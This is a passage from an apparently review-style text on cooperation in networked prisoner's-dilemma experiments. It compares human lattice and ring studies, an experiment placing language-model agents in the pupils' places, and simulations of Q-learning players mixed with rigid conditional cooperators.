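| Rand and colleagues, laboratory | about 8 | 2 | 6 | 3 | stable |
| Rand and colleagues, online | about 24 | 2 | 4 and 6 | 2.2 | stable in the second half |
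| Rand and colleagues, online | about 24 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | stable in the second half |

The benefit-to-cost ratios on the 4 × 4 and 13 × 13 lattices were below the critical ratio, so the decline of cooperation there does not contradict the rule. The 4 × 4 lattice would have needed more than twice the benefit to reach the critical ratio. The online rings with four neighbours only narrowly met the condition, and a group of fewer than 20 players would not have met it. Online groups ranged from 15 to 34 players.

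The 25 × 25 lattice met the condition, and cooperation still fell by half. Rand and colleagues object that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran each network only once, and that school pupils may experiment more than older players. A single run is weak evidence because players on one network influence one another, so all 625 count as one observation. But cooperation declined in the same way on the irregular network, which also met the simple condition, with about three neighbours per player on average. A steady drop among more than a thousand people is also unlikely to come from the random fluctuations that eliminate cooperators on a small lattice. The idea that pupils experiment more is a guess, which could be tested using their recorded choices.

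It is also unclear why the rule b/c > k worked on the rings. The theory assumes that players copy successful neighbours, but the pupils and the Madrid students showed no sign of doing so. Rand and colleagues suggest that people may keep cooperating as long as they do not lose by it, since when b/c exceeds k, a cooperator with just one cooperating neighbour earns more than it would if everyone defected. That cannot explain the difference from the other experiments, because cooperation collapsed with payoffs of 7, 10 and 0, under which a cooperator also never earns less than it would among defectors.

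Reciprocity may explain part of the result. With only two neighbours, each player is half of what each neighbour responds to, and a larger benefit makes a neighbour's cooperation worth more. Reciprocity would also produce clusters, because reciprocating neighbours come to act alike. Rand and colleagues point out that players also had fixed neighbours in the failed experiments, and that the effect of b/c > k remained after they controlled for b/c. These points rule out repetition alone as the explanation, but not a form of reciprocity that works best with few neighbours and high benefits.

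The experiments therefore show that fixed neighbours can sustain human cooperation on small rings when the benefit is high, but none shows it on a square lattice. The missing test would use several separate square lattices, with four neighbours per player and a benefit well above four times the cost.

### Language models in the pupils' places

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated the pupils' experiment with large language models, programs that generate text in response to instructions. They used the same two networks, payoffs and sequence of reshuffled links. A separate copy of a model made each player's decisions. It received its own and its neighbours' last choices and earnings, and replied with one of two colours, which stood for cooperation and defection. The researchers instructed it to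 maximise its own earnings and described its neighbours as human. They say this description changed its behaviour substantially.

They first compared nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on the 625-site lattice. These were two Llama 3.1 models, altered versions of both, a Llama 4 model, two DeepSeek models, one SmolLM model and Qwen3 32B. Cooperation varied widely between the models and was highest for Qwen3. The researchers used Llama 4 for most of the later work because it came closest to the pupils, so its good match on the lattice is partly a result of selection.

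The table gives the percentage of rounds in which players cooperated. The figure in brackets is the standard deviation across players.

| Network | Pupils | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| lattice, fixed neighbours | 36.8 (17.0) | 29.1 (6.9) |
| lattice, reshuffled | 29.2 (20.9) | 23.8 (4.7) |
| irregular network, fixed neighbours | 40.5 (15.8) | 31.4 (14.8) |
| irregular network, reshuffled | 32.2 (20.9) | 36.1 (8.9) |

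With fixed neighbours, the models' cooperation dropped early and then levelled off, as the pupils' did. It was similar on the two networks, but averaged 8 to 9 percentage points lower than the pupils'. In the table, the pupils also cooperated about 8 points more with fixed neighbours than with reshuffled ones. The network may not be the cause, because the reshuffled rounds always came second, after the pupils had learned what to expect.

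Individual behaviour matched much less well. If every player cooperated at random 29.1 per cent of the time for 51 rounds, their cooperation rates would have a standard deviation of 6.4 points. The Llama 4 players on the fixed lattice varied hardly more than that, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points, and Qwen3 also produced narrow distributions. The pupils on the lattice varied about two and a half times as much as the Llama 4 players, with a standard deviation of 17.0 points. Identical players choosing at random would have differed by only 6.8 points, contrary to Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues' suggestion that independent random choices could largely explain the differences between pupils.

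The models also responded to their neighbours differently from the pupils. The largest errors occurred on the fixed lattice, where the predicted chance of cooperating after cooperating in the previous round was typically off by about 40 percentage points. After defecting, the models responded to cooperating neighbours in the opposite direction to the pupils. When Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced 20 per cent of the models with players who chose at random, the 40-point error fell to about 25 points and players repeated their previous choice about as often as the pupils did, but the response to neighbours still did not match that of the pupils.

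Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues conclude that language models cannot currently replace human subjects. Their results cover one game, one set of instructions and one size of each network, so they do not show how cooperation among language models depends on lattice size.

### Players who learn from their own payoffs

A player can also learn from its own past earnings without copying anyone. According to *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, such learning reproduces moody conditional cooperation, and the results hardly depend on population structure.

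*Evolution of cooperation in a bimodal mixture of conditional cooperators* (February 2025) examines such learners on a square lattice with four neighbours. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 1.1 and the cooperator loses 0.1. This is a donation game in which the cost is 9 per cent of the benefit. Under pairwise comparison at K = 0.1, cooperators on such a lattice die out when the cost reaches about 2 per cent of the benefit.

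The learners use Q-learning, a method in which a player keeps a score for each action in each situation. Here the situation is the number of cooperators, from 0 to 5, among the player and its neighbours. After each round, the player updates the score Q of the action it took:

new Q = 0.9 × old Q + 0.1 × (payoff + 0.9 × best score in the new situation).

The Q-learner then takes the action with the higher score, except for a 0.5 per cent chance of taking the other. In a neighbourhood where everyone cooperates, the score for cooperating settles near 8.3 because it includes the value of future cooperation. Defecting once gains only 0.1 and risks losing that future cooperation. A lattice containing only Q-learners reaches about 47 per cent cooperation.

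The other players are rigid and cooperate only if at least a fixed number of their neighbours cooperated in the last round. If that number is three, a lattice of only rigid players with a random start ends with everyone defecting. Adding Q-learners prevents this if there are not too many rigid players. When players' roles are fixed, cooperation is highest with about 30 per cent rigid players, and well above the level among Q-learners alone.

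The effect is sharper when every player switches between the two modes, acting rigidly in each round with probability ρ and learning otherwise. Cooperation drops from about 75 to about 25 per cent at ρ ≈ 0.33, and to almost nothing at ρ ≈ 0.41. At low ρ, players in learning mode cooperate often enough to meet the rigid rule's condition in some places, which rewards them for cooperating, and these areas spread. At higher ρ they fail to meet it and learn to defect, which makes the condition still harder to meet. Even then, all-D is not an absorbing state, because players in learning mode occasionally try the other action. At ρ = 0.5, about 25 of the 10,000 players on a 100 × 100 lattice would do so in each round.

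Just below the first drop, the share of cooperators fluctuates widely on a 100 × 100 lattice but hardly at all on a 300 × 300 one. Clusters of defectors grow and shrink among the cooperators, and larger lattices contain more clusters, so their changes average out. If the clusters change independently, tripling the side of the lattice should cut the fluctuations to a third.

The average level of cooperation was the same at every lattice size tested. None of the simulated lattices was as small as those in the human experiments, where a single cluster of defectors might cover every site.
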